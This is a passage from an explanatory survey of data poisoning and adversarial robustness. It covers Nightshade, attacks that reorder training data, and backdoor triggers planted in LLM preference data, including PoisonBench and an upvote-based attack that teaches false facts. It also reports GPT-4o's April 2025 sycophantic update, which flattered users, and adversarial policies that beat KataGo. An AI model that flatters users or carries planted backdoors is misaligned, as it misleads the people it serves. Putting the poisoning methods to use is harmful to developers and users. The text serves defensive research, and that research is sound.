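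Pretrained models are probably the biggest problem for data owners. Most perturbation methods are designed for networks trained from scratch, but developers often start from an existing one. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports that pretraining greatly weakens existing protections, especially when the developer freezes some layers. This fits the experiment by Dang and colleagues, in which early layers from a clean network helped the rest learn properly.

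*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) offers some evidence on the other side, as its perturbations lowered accuracy at every tested mixture of clean and altered data. But the perturbations do active harm only if the model does worse than one trained on the clean part alone. A drop compared with an entirely clean dataset would be weak evidence of this, since removing the altered pictures also lowers accuracy.

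Liu and colleagues accept that developers will always find ways to learn from pictures that people can still recognise. A model adversarially trained on their own unlearnable data reached 83.36% accuracy, compared with 86.41% for one trained the same way on clean data. They still consider it a practical success for the data owner that developers need extra computing. That is reasonable against someone training a small model on a tight budget, but a company that can afford the extra computing loses only about three percentage points of accuracy.

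### Nightshade and the artists who use it

Image generators learn to connect words with pictures, so an attacker can corrupt the meaning of one word without damaging everything else. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding et al., 2024) describes a tool for doing this. To corrupt "dog", for example, the tool alters a picture of a dog so that the generator's internal description of it resembles that of a cat. People still see a dog, and the caption is still "dog", but a generator trained on enough such pictures draws cats when a user asks for dogs.

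The attack needs few poisoned pictures because each concept has a small share of the data. A generator may train on billions of pictures, but Shan and colleagues found that typically only thousands relate to any one concept. If a concept has 2,000 genuine pictures, 100 poisoned ones make up almost 5% of its examples, but only 0.00001% of a dataset of a billion. The attack also needs fewer pictures because the poisoned ones all push the model towards the same wrong concept, whereas genuine pictures of dogs differ widely.

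Shan and colleagues reported that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could control what Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, drew for a chosen prompt. The poisoning also affected what it drew for related words. When they attacked many concepts at once, the model lost much of its general ability to draw what users asked for.

Nightshade's makers present it as a defence for artists whose pictures companies collect despite requests not to. Artists can't easily find out whether a company has used their pictures, and most can't afford to sue. Like the campaigns that serve false text to crawlers, Nightshade is meant to make unlicensed data more expensive to use, so that developers are better off paying for a licence. This argument doesn't require the damage to be permanent, only that developers have to spend money on checking and cleaning the data.

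One objection is that a company could use the same tool to corrupt pictures of a rival's products. The tool may also harm people who never took artists' work without permission, such as a developer who licensed pictures from a library without knowing that some were poisoned, or the users of the finished generator. And artists who trust the protection after it has stopped working may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline.

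Removal tools make the last objection more serious. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes two. Noisy Upscaling covers the perturbation with random noise, then uses an image generator to restore a clean picture. LightShed works because anyone can run the protection tools. Its developers protected pictures they already had, trained a network on the original and protected versions to estimate the perturbation, and subtracted the estimate from new pictures. They reported in 2025 that LightShed detected Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy. According to the 2026 paper, general-purpose image-editing models can also remove protections, so a developer may not need a special tool.

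A developer who can detect protected pictures can leave them out of the training data instead of cleaning them. This takes less work and respects the artist's wishes, so a detector need not defeat Nightshade's purpose.

### Harm from the order of clean examples

Developers usually train on small batches of examples in random order. After each batch, the program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on that batch. Random order keeps the batches representative on average, but developers rarely check that the order was random.

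Suppose a model has one parameter with the value 5. Batch A pulls it towards 0 and batch B towards 10, and each step covers half the distance. Training on A and then B gives 2.5 and then 6.25, while B and then A gives 7.5 and then 3.75, so the order changes the result by 2.5. If each step covers only 1% of the distance, the order changes the result by 0.001, which is 2,500 times less for steps 50 times smaller.

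Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, derive the same relationship for a full epoch. If *g_j* is the gradient for batch *j* at the starting parameters θ₁, and *H_j* describes how that gradient changes as the parameters move, then after *N* batches

θ_(N+1) ≈ θ₁ − η Σ_j g_j + η² Σ_j Σ_(k<j) H_j g_k

Only the second sum depends on the order of the batches, so the attacker chooses an order that makes that sum harmful.

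The attacker needs no access to the model. In the experiments, the attack program recorded the data during the first epoch and trained a separate small model on it. From then on, it ranked examples by the small model's loss and supplied them in one of four orders, such as lowest to highest. It either reordered whole batches or regrouped the examples into new batches. The table gives the range of test accuracy across the four orders, using the best version of the attacked model saved during each training run. CIFAR-100 is a set of photographs in 100 classes, and AGNews is a set of news articles.

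| Dataset | No attack | Whole batches reordered | Examples regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AGNews | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

For the regrouped photographs, even these low figures come from the first epoch, before the attack began. After that, accuracy was close to random guessing in almost every epoch. In a separate test, one epoch of attack still lowered accuracy 90 epochs later, though sometimes by as little as 3 points.

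Reordering whole batches did much less harm when the program drew new batches in every epoch, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.6 points. The CIFAR-10 runs also used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.1, compared with its usual default of 0.001. Since the effect of order grows with the square of the learning rate, these results probably overstate the danger to a model trained with ordinary settings.

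Later work also points to smaller effects. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) tested an attacker who chose only a short run of examples at the start of training. Accuracy fell, but the model kept learning, and the paper calls the effect modest.

A bad order can also arise by accident. Developers of speech models sometimes sort recordings by length to save computation. In *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), keeping batches sorted from long to short throughout training raised perplexity by 2.9, or about 9%, compared with shuffling the same batches. Sorting from short to long raised it by about 2%. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a fixed order that placed consecutive answers next to each other prevented a small network from learning arithmetic stably.

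Shumailov and colleagues also planted a backdoor with clean examples. Their program searched for ordinary photographs whose combined gradient resembled that of photographs with a trigger, then trained the model on the ordinary ones. With a trigger that covered 30% of the picture, the attack worked 91% of the time when the attacker had access to the model, and between 49% and 68% of the time without access. Results varied widely with the class the attacker chose. A less conspicuous trigger worked only about 17% of the time without access, compared with 10% by chance.

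### Who could change the order, and how to catch them

To carry out these attacks, an attacker has to control something between the stored data and the training program, such as the disk software, the storage service or the code that draws random samples. Someone who only posts web pages doesn't have that access. An attacker who does could often alter the data instead, but reordering leaves every file unchanged, so hash checks on the dataset don't detect it.

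Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. One way is to generate the order of the examples from a seed, a starting number from which a program always produces the same shuffle. The training program records which examples it receives, and a separate machine recalculates the order from the seed and compares it with the record. If training stops at the first mismatch, the attacker can affect very few steps. This check also catches the backdoor attack, because that attack substitutes or repeats examples.

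At 8 bytes per document, the log for one pass through 100 million documents takes only 0.8 gigabytes. The training program has to identify the examples from their contents, for instance by hashing them, because a compromised loader could report false names. The developer should choose the seed after fixing the dataset, preferably with input from two people. Otherwise, an insider could try many seeds and pick a harmful one.

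### Voting among models trained on separate data

Partition voting limits how many models any one example can influence, so unlike the defences so far, it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) divides the training data into partitions, trains one classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote. A hash of each example's contents determines its partition, so adding or removing one example affects only one partition and changes at most one vote. This holds only if training on the same partition always gives the same classifier, so the developer also has to fix the random seeds and the order of the examples.

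The vote yields a certificate, a proof that a prediction cannot change unless an attacker alters more than a stated number of training examples. Suppose 100 classifiers vote, with 61 for "safe", 30 for "spam" and 9 for other labels. In the worst case, each poisoned example moves one vote from "safe" to "spam" and narrows the gap by two. Fifteen poisoned examples would leave the vote at 46 to 45, and a sixteenth could reverse it. The certificate is therefore 15, which is half the gap of 31, rounded down.

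That figure applies to examples an attacker inserts or deletes. Rewriting an example can change its hash and move it to another partition, which affects two votes. The certificate against rewritten examples is therefore only 7. If the attacker can change only labels, the developer can leave the label out of the hash, which restores the certificate to 15.

The certificate holds for any poisoning method, including backdoors planted through the training data. But it covers one prediction at a time and shows only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

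The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each classifier sees so little data. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, a network trained on a random tenth of CIFAR-10 scored 82.6%, about 12 percentage points less than one trained on all of it. Voting recovers some of the loss, but each partition usually holds less than a tenth of the data. With 50 partitions, Levine and Feizi classified about 70% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly and could certify half of the test set against nine inserted examples.

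Later versions get stronger guarantees from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains more classifiers on overlapping sets of partitions. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting, in which every classifier chooses between the two leading labels. This raised certified accuracy, the share of predictions that are both correct and certified, by up to 3% or 4% over the basic methods. The tests used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, all small pictures with a fixed list of labels.

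Partitioning the training data is much less practical for a large language model. A certificate against 250 inserted documents requires a gap of at least 500 votes, so even a unanimous vote needs about 500 partitions. Dividing 100 billion tokens among them leaves 200 million each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model with 10 million parameters, compared with 5 billion for the undivided data. The small models would write far worse text, and making them larger would not supply the missing data. Every answer would also require running all 500 models.

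Free text is also hard to vote on, since two models rarely give the same answer in the same words. The models could vote on each token instead, but the certificate for a whole answer is then only as strong as the certificate for the token with the closest vote. Partition voting is more practical for a spam filter or another small classifier, where the developer can train many models and has enough examples for each partition.

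## Learning from users and paid raters

Developers also train models on people's feedback on the models' answers. Some pay raters to compare two answers, and some collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ordinary users. If a developer trains on users' votes, an attacker needs only an account to add to the training data.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter in March 2016. The company promised on Tay's website that the bot would get smarter the more people chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within 24 hours, the bot had denied the Holocaust and Microsoft had switched it off, according to the BBC's *Tay*.

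Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, blamed Tay's offensive tweets on a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft did not disclose what the vulnerability was. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* said users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that Tay posted some of the offensive tweets because users asked it to repeat their words, and composed others itself.

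Tay could repeat a user's sentence without learning anything from it. The tweets it composed itself may have come from training on users' messages, but the bot may also have just picked up the tone of the conversation it was in. Tay is therefore weaker evidence of data poisoning than its fame suggests. Users more clearly exploited Microsoft's decision to let strangers' messages shape the bot's public posts without anyone reviewing them first.

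### How a vote changes a model

The reward model used in preference tuning gives each answer a score *r*, and the training program usually fits the scores to people's choices with the formula

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If A scores 1 point higher than B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73%, and with a 3-point lead it is 95%.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and instead compares the language model with a frozen copy of itself from before the tuning. An answer's score is β, a setting the developer chooses, times the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to write that answer than the copy is. Training widens the preferred answer's lead in score over the rejected one. As with a classifier, pairs that the model already gets right teach it little, and a lead of 3 cuts a pair's influence to about a tenth of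 what it would be with no lead.

DPO can raise the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's without making the preferred answer common. Suppose the model initially writes the preferred answer 0.1% of the time and the rejected one 10% of the time. If training cuts the rejected answer to 0.01% and leaves the preferred one at 0.1%, the model ranks the pair as the rater did but still almost never writes the preferred answer.

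Another method, KTO, uses single votes instead of pairs. It makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely. With either method, users can vote only on what the model has written. Many developers therefore expected feedback to change a model's tone and style but not its factual claims.

### Teaching false facts with upvotes

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested this assumption at MIT in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025). They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 feedback records, 10% of them poisoned to make the model treat invented animals as real, repeat fake financial news or write code that skips a security check.

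In the first experiment, the attacker could put false answers directly into the training data. After KTO training, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed anything wrong.

An ordinary user can't insert an answer, so the attacker has to get the model to write it. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then approves the false one when it appears. The random choice matters because the attacker can't approve a statement the model never writes, and approval can't raise the probability of one it always writes. Given such requests, Zephyr produced the false statement 68% of the time and GPT-5, a much stronger model, 43%. The researchers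 did not train GPT-5 on the results.

This attack was weaker. On multiple-choice questions about invented animals, the model went from choosing the false answer 5% of the time to 51%, or to 65% when the attacker's request also included the question that later users would ask. Each question had two options, so 51% is about what guessing would give. The model no longer favored the true answer, but it didn't consistently choose the false one either. For fake news, the share of false answers rose from 34% to 80.7%.

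Open answers about invented animals and fake news hardly changed, even when 40% of 5,000 records were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 records, half of them poisoned, 16% of open answers were false. Insecure code was easier to teach, appearing in 60% of open answers with the standard 200 poisoned records. Hillel and colleagues suggest that a model can already write insecure code, so training only has to make that code more likely, whereas an invented animal contradicts what the model has learned.

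In the fake-news experiments, the number of poisoned records again mattered more than their share of the data. A hundred poisoned records were enough to produce a statistically significant effect, and the attack still succeeded 73% of the time when clean records outnumbered poisoned ones by a hundred to one. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback on other subjects pushes the model in unrelated directions, so it does not cancel the effect of the poisoned records.

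With DPO, the false answer appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open answers. The paper calls these effects comparable to KTO's, but they are far smaller than the 51% and 65% above. The choice of tuning method may matter a good deal, though one experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from DPO itself.

The researchers simulated the feedback, took the ordinary records from a public dataset, and trained models with about 7 billion parameters. On a live service, other users might vote against fake news, though few would ask about an invented animal. Commercial developers may also filter feedback in ways that outsiders can't test. The experiments show that votes can change more than a model's style, but they don't show that one user could do this to a commercial chatbot.

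Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, showed that attackers can also poison the training data of safety classifiers that developers retrain automatically.

### Poisoned comparisons from raters

A paid rater or a firm that supplies comparisons may be able to write answers as well as judge them. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested what such an attacker could do to 22 open models. They altered 3% of one preference dataset so that the preferred answers mentioned a chosen name, such as Tesla, whenever the question ended with a common short phrase. After training the models with DPO, they measured how much more often each one mentioned the name than a clean model did.

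The average increase over four names ranged from 0.7 to 82 percentage points across models. Model size did not explain the difference. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger model was slightly more resistant. A developer therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to another, even within the same family.

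Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share *r* from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the name's frequency *f* rose roughly in a straight line. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, their equation amounts to

f ≈ e^(143.37r − 7.41)

This equation gives 0.25% at 1% poison, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Each extra half a percentage point of poison roughly doubles the frequency. By this equation, the first 1% of poison has very little effect on Llama, which conflicts with the paper's conclusion that even a minimal amount can change a model substantially. The equation is only a rough guide, however. For Qwen-1.5-14B, the corresponding equation predicts about 6.5% at 3% poison, but the main experiment found an increase of 65 percentage points.

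In another attack, Fu and colleagues altered 5% of a different dataset by swapping the preferred and rejected answers and adding the trigger phrase to the questions. When the trigger was present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, while honesty fell by at most 12.

The behaviour also spread to triggers that were not in the training data. The researchers marked clean examples with the years 2022 and 2023, and poisoned ones with 2024 and 2025. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was also low for the two unseen years, at 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027. A developer who finds a trigger in the data and blocks only that exact phrase may leave similar triggers working.

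Changing the tuning method helped only a little. In a test on Llama-2-7B, a variant of DPO called IPO reduced the average damage from 30 points to 23, but the poisoned model also behaved less normally when the trigger was absent. Another variant, rDPO, which is designed for mislabelled preferences, reduced the damage by little more than one point.

Two papers from October 2026 help explain when DPO resists poisoning. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, 10% of the preference pairs were designed to teach a model to criticise AI when a question touched on AI. The attack succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model, although both had learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs. The paper suggests that DPO changed how the models ranked the two answers more than it changed what they wrote. A developer who checks only the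 rankings could therefore overestimate the damage.

*DPOison-VL* (2026) reports a more persistent attack on a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. With 8% of the pairs poisoned, the attack still worked after five passes through the data, and on two of three tasks it was already strong after the second.

### Flipping labels in stored data

Someone who can edit a stored preference dataset can poison it by swapping the winner and loser of existing comparisons. In May 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed which labels such an attacker would choose. They studied a simplified model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features and learns by DPO. Flipping comparison *i* then changes the training gradient by a vector that does not depend on the model's current weights:

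v_i = o_i β Δψ_i

Here o_i is +1 or −1, depending on which answer won, and Δψ_i is the difference between the two answers' features. These vectors add up, so the attacker looks for the smallest set of comparisons whose sum would make training produce the desired behaviour.

If the required change has length *G*, the attacker needs at least *G*/(2β) flips, because no vector is longer than 2β. With *G* = 6 and β = 0.1, that is 30 flips. Yang and colleagues also prove that no attack with *K* or fewer flips can succeed if

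G − ε > √K × ‖V‖

where ε is the error the attacker will accept and ‖V‖ measures how strongly the vectors can combine in one direction. If ‖V‖ is 0.6 and ε is 0, this rules out any attack with fewer than 100 flips. A dataset whose comparisons differ in many ways has a smaller ‖V‖ than one of the same size in which they all turn on the same feature, so varied data are harder to attack.

This certificate is narrower than the one from partition voting. It covers one target behaviour at a time, and the proof applies to the simplified model, not to a full language model. The experiments were also small. Using real preference data, Yang and colleagues flipped the labels on 7 of 50 comparisons or 10 of 401, then tested whether their methods could find the flips. In a test with 50 comparisons, both methods found all seven. The model trained on the flipped labels was about 19 times as far from the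 clean model as from the attacker's target.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many new comparisons an attacker would need to add to impose a complete set of behaviours on a model. According to Yang and colleagues, that number grows in proportion to the size of the existing dataset. This is consistent with the MIT result, because that attacker wanted to change answers on only one narrow subject. The two attacks differ in scope, as a backdoor differs from general degradation.

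A hash of the dataset, calculated when the raters finish, would reveal whether someone flipped a label later, but not whether a rater gave dishonest answers from the start.

### Harm without an attacker

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day.

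OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the votes probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

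Even a useful signal can do this. Suppose an honest correction scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' votes, while flattery scores 0.6 and 0.9. If votes have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the correction scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* overall and flattery scores 0.6 + 0.3*w*. Flattery scores higher once *w* exceeds one third, even if every user votes honestly.

OpenAI's usual tests of the model looked good, and the users who tried it in a small comparison seemed to like it. That comparison relied partly on the same kind of votes as the training, so it was also biased towards agreeable answers. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and launched the model anyway. It has since promised to add one and to let behavioural problems block a release.

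A limit on fake accounts would not have prevented this. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may reduce flattery, but users can also stay satisfied with wrong advice for a long time. Replacing the votes with an LLM judge would train the model on the judge's errors instead.

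### What a limit per account achieves

Suppose one account supplies 200 of 2,000 feedback records, the same share as in the MIT experiments. If the developer uses at most five records from any account, the attacker's share falls from 10% to 5/1,805, or about 0.3%. But an attacker with forty accounts can submit five records from each and get back to 10%, so how much the limit helps depends on how hard it is to obtain accounts.

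It may also discard honest feedback, because some ordinary users vote often. The last column of the table assumes that the limit cuts the 1,800 ordinary records to 900.

| Attacker's accounts | Limit per account | Attacker's records | Share if all 1,800 ordinary records remain | Share if only 900 remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 5.3% | 10% |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 10% | 18.2% |

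The attacker with forty accounts could end up with a larger share of the records than if there were no limit. Before adopting a limit, a developer should therefore count how many ordinary records it would remove.

The attacker's expense is the number of records needed, divided by the limit per account and multiplied by the price of an account. If the limit is five records and free accounts cost $1 each on the black market, 200 records cost $40. If only subscribers who pay $20 can vote, the same records cost $800. The higher price protects the data better, but the model then learns only from people who can afford a subscription. Public rankings of models have the same weakness, because attackers can vote through fake accounts.

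Also limiting the number of records per subject would make extra accounts less useful to an attacker. Forty accounts that all approve claims about the same unknown animal stand out more than one busy account. The limit would also catch genuine bursts of interest, such as after a major news event, so a person should review the records before deleting them.

### Delays, trusted raters and factual checks

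Holding feedback for a month before training gives the developer time to close fake accounts and remove their votes. This takes little computing, but the model learns more slowly from honest complaints. An attacker can respond by making accounts early and using them normally for a while. Delay works best against a sudden attack like the one on Tay, where users' messages affected public posts within hours.

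Trusted raters can recheck a sample of users' votes, or replace those votes on subjects where mistakes are dangerous. They are slower and more expensive than users, and a limit of five records won't work for people hired to make thousands of judgements. The developer can instead assign several raters at random to each comparison. If 5% of raters are dishonest, a group of three will have a dishonest majority only 0.7% of the time, but using three raters triples the cost. One dishonest rater can also still decide any comparison on which the other two disagree.

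Developers can check the model instead of the voters by asking it the same factual questions before and after each update and investigating the answers that changed. The MIT results showed that general knowledge tests are too broad for this. The feedback itself is a better source of questions, because an attacker has to repeat a claim many times to teach it to the model this way. Software can extract claims from approved answers, and people can then check the ones the updated model has started to accept.

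These checks should include both multiple-choice and open questions. In the MIT experiments, multiple-choice answers changed long before open answers did, so they can give an early warning. Code needs a separate check, such as running a security scanner on programs the model wrote before and after the update.

Factual checks are probably the most useful of these measures against a patient attacker with many accounts, because they don't depend on identifying who voted. They require two sets of test runs per update, and people to examine the changes. But they would have missed GPT-4o's flattery, so the developer should also test the model with questions in which the user is wrong and count how often it agrees.

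## Designing tests that reveal hidden damage

Asking a model the same questions before and after an update reveals damage only if some of the questions test what the attacker changed. Even then, developers may overlook the damage, because they often judge a release by its average score on clean test data. That average can stay almost the same even when the model stops working for a small group of users.

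### What an average hides

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 2,000 items, 40 of which come from speakers of one dialect. The classifier gets 95% right, both overall and for this group. An attack then lowers its accuracy on the group to 45% without changing its accuracy for everyone else. The group's correct answers drop from 38 to 18, which lowers the total from 1,900 to 1,880 and overall accuracy from 95% to 94%.

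The standard error of a score *p* on *n* items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It measures how much the score would typically vary from one random set of items to another. The table gives it in percentage points after each score, with the two tests treated as independent samples.

| Items | Before | After | Drop | Standard error of the drop | Drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 95% (0.49) | 94% (0.53) | 1 point | 0.72 | 1.4 |
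| The group's 40 | 95% (3.4) | 45% (7.9) | 50 points | 8.6 | 5.8 |

A drop of less than about two standard errors is hard to tell from chance, so the overall score gives the developer no clear reason to investigate. The score on the 40 items shows the damage clearly, even though it is much less precise than the overall score.

Running both versions on the same items makes the comparison more sensitive, but it may still miss the damage. Retraining usually changes some answers for no important reason. If the damage makes 20 answers wrong, and retraining also changes 50 others from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, the new version loses 70 items and gains 50. That difference of 20 is only 1.8 times its standard error of about 11 (√120).

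### Attacks on subgroups

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) showed that attackers could deliberately make a variety of models fail on one group's ordinary inputs, without the trigger that a backdoor needs.

*Fragile Giants* (2024) describes how an attacker can pick a group to target by clustering examples according to how a model represents them internally, then flip the labels in one cluster. That cluster may not match any category a developer would think to list, such as age or region. But the developer can cluster the test data the same way and measure accuracy for each cluster.

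*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that some groups in Adult, a standard dataset of census records, are much easier to damage than others, even with the best attacks available. A developer who tests an attack on one group therefore learns little about the rest.

### Poison tied to a dialect

Writing style can also identify a group. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (July 2025), Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine tried to make models hostile to people who write in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. They used ChatGPT to write prompts in the dialect and paired them with toxic answers based on ten racial stereotypes. They then mixed between 4 and 200 of these pairs into ordinary training examples and used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.2 models with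 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

They then gave each model prompts in the dialect and the same prompts translated into standard American English. They scored the answers with Detoxify, a classifier that gives more toxic text a higher score.

| Poisoned pairs | Ordinary examples | 1 billion: dialect | 1 billion: standard | 3 billion: dialect | 3 billion: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
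| 4 | about 4,000 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 40 | about 4,000 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 200 | about 4,000 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

In every row, the dialect prompts received more toxic answers than the standard ones, even from the clean models. With 200 poisoned pairs among about 4,000 examples, toxicity rose sharply in both models, mostly on the dialect prompts.

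Abbas and colleagues also conclude that very small amounts of poison are enough and that larger models are more susceptible, but their results support this much less well. The larger model scored below its clean baseline in four of the six poisoned runs. With 200 poisoned pairs among 15,000 examples, the smaller model reached its highest score while the larger one stayed at 2.4. Some of these swings may be due to chance, because the table has no clean run with 15,000 examples and only one figure per setting. The effect was steadier in Mistral-7B, the largest of the four models they report, which scored 1.0 when clean and 14.5 and 20.0 in the two runs with 200 poisoned pairs.

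The experiment didn't include the same toxic answers paired with prompts in standard English or some other distinctive style, so it shows that a dialect can act as a trigger, but not that it works better than another style would.

The choice of measure also affected how much harm the test detected. GPT-4o, used as a judge, found stereotypes in 72% of the larger model's answers at the highest share of poison, including in answers that Detoxify rated as mild, because a polite answer can still imply that the writer is a criminal. However, the judge was given the prompts as well as the answers, so its own associations with the dialect may have affected its ratings. A developer can reduce this risk by hiding the prompt from the judge and having people check a sample.

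### What self-play left untested

Subgroup tests depend on someone choosing the right groups. KataGo, a Go program released in 2019, failed on inputs that hardly anyone had thought to try.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to try to surround territory. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, and a search to explore how the game might continue. Its search budget is the number of visits per move, roughly the number of positions it examines.

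KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. In theory, an idealised form of self-play arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But KataGo trained mostly on positions that two copies of itself would create. If neither copy knew how to punish a mistake, the mistake did not lose games, so training did not correct it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary to find such mistakes. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters.

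The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Repeating the attack on the patched program revealed a more serious flaw. The second adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost the ring. The adversary itself plays badly enough to lose to amateurs.

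More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, but a person can use what it learned without any computing. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games.

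David Wu, KataGo's developer, describes the cause in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. To survive, a group usually needs two eyes, which are enclosed points that the opponent can't fill. Checking the points around an eye normally shows whether it is real, but this check fails for a group that loops back on itself. Such groups are rare in the training games, so training did little to teach the network the exception. People can usually grasp it after a few examples.

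### Three defences against the Go attack

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of fixing the flaw:

- KataGo's developer had started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with circular groups.
- The researchers trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's games in each round played against the latest adversary.
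- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table includes one figure, the 27%, from the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defended program | New adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
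|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Circular attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Circular attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Circular attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
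| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Circular attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks they were trained on. The program with added positions never lost to the original adversary, so a developer who tested only with that adversary would have thought the problem was solved. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This attack doesn't use a ring, and training it took 6% as much computing as training the program it beat.

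The defences did increase the computing needed for attacks. When the nine-round program searched eight times as much, the separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4%. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them, so progress depends on finding them with less computing.

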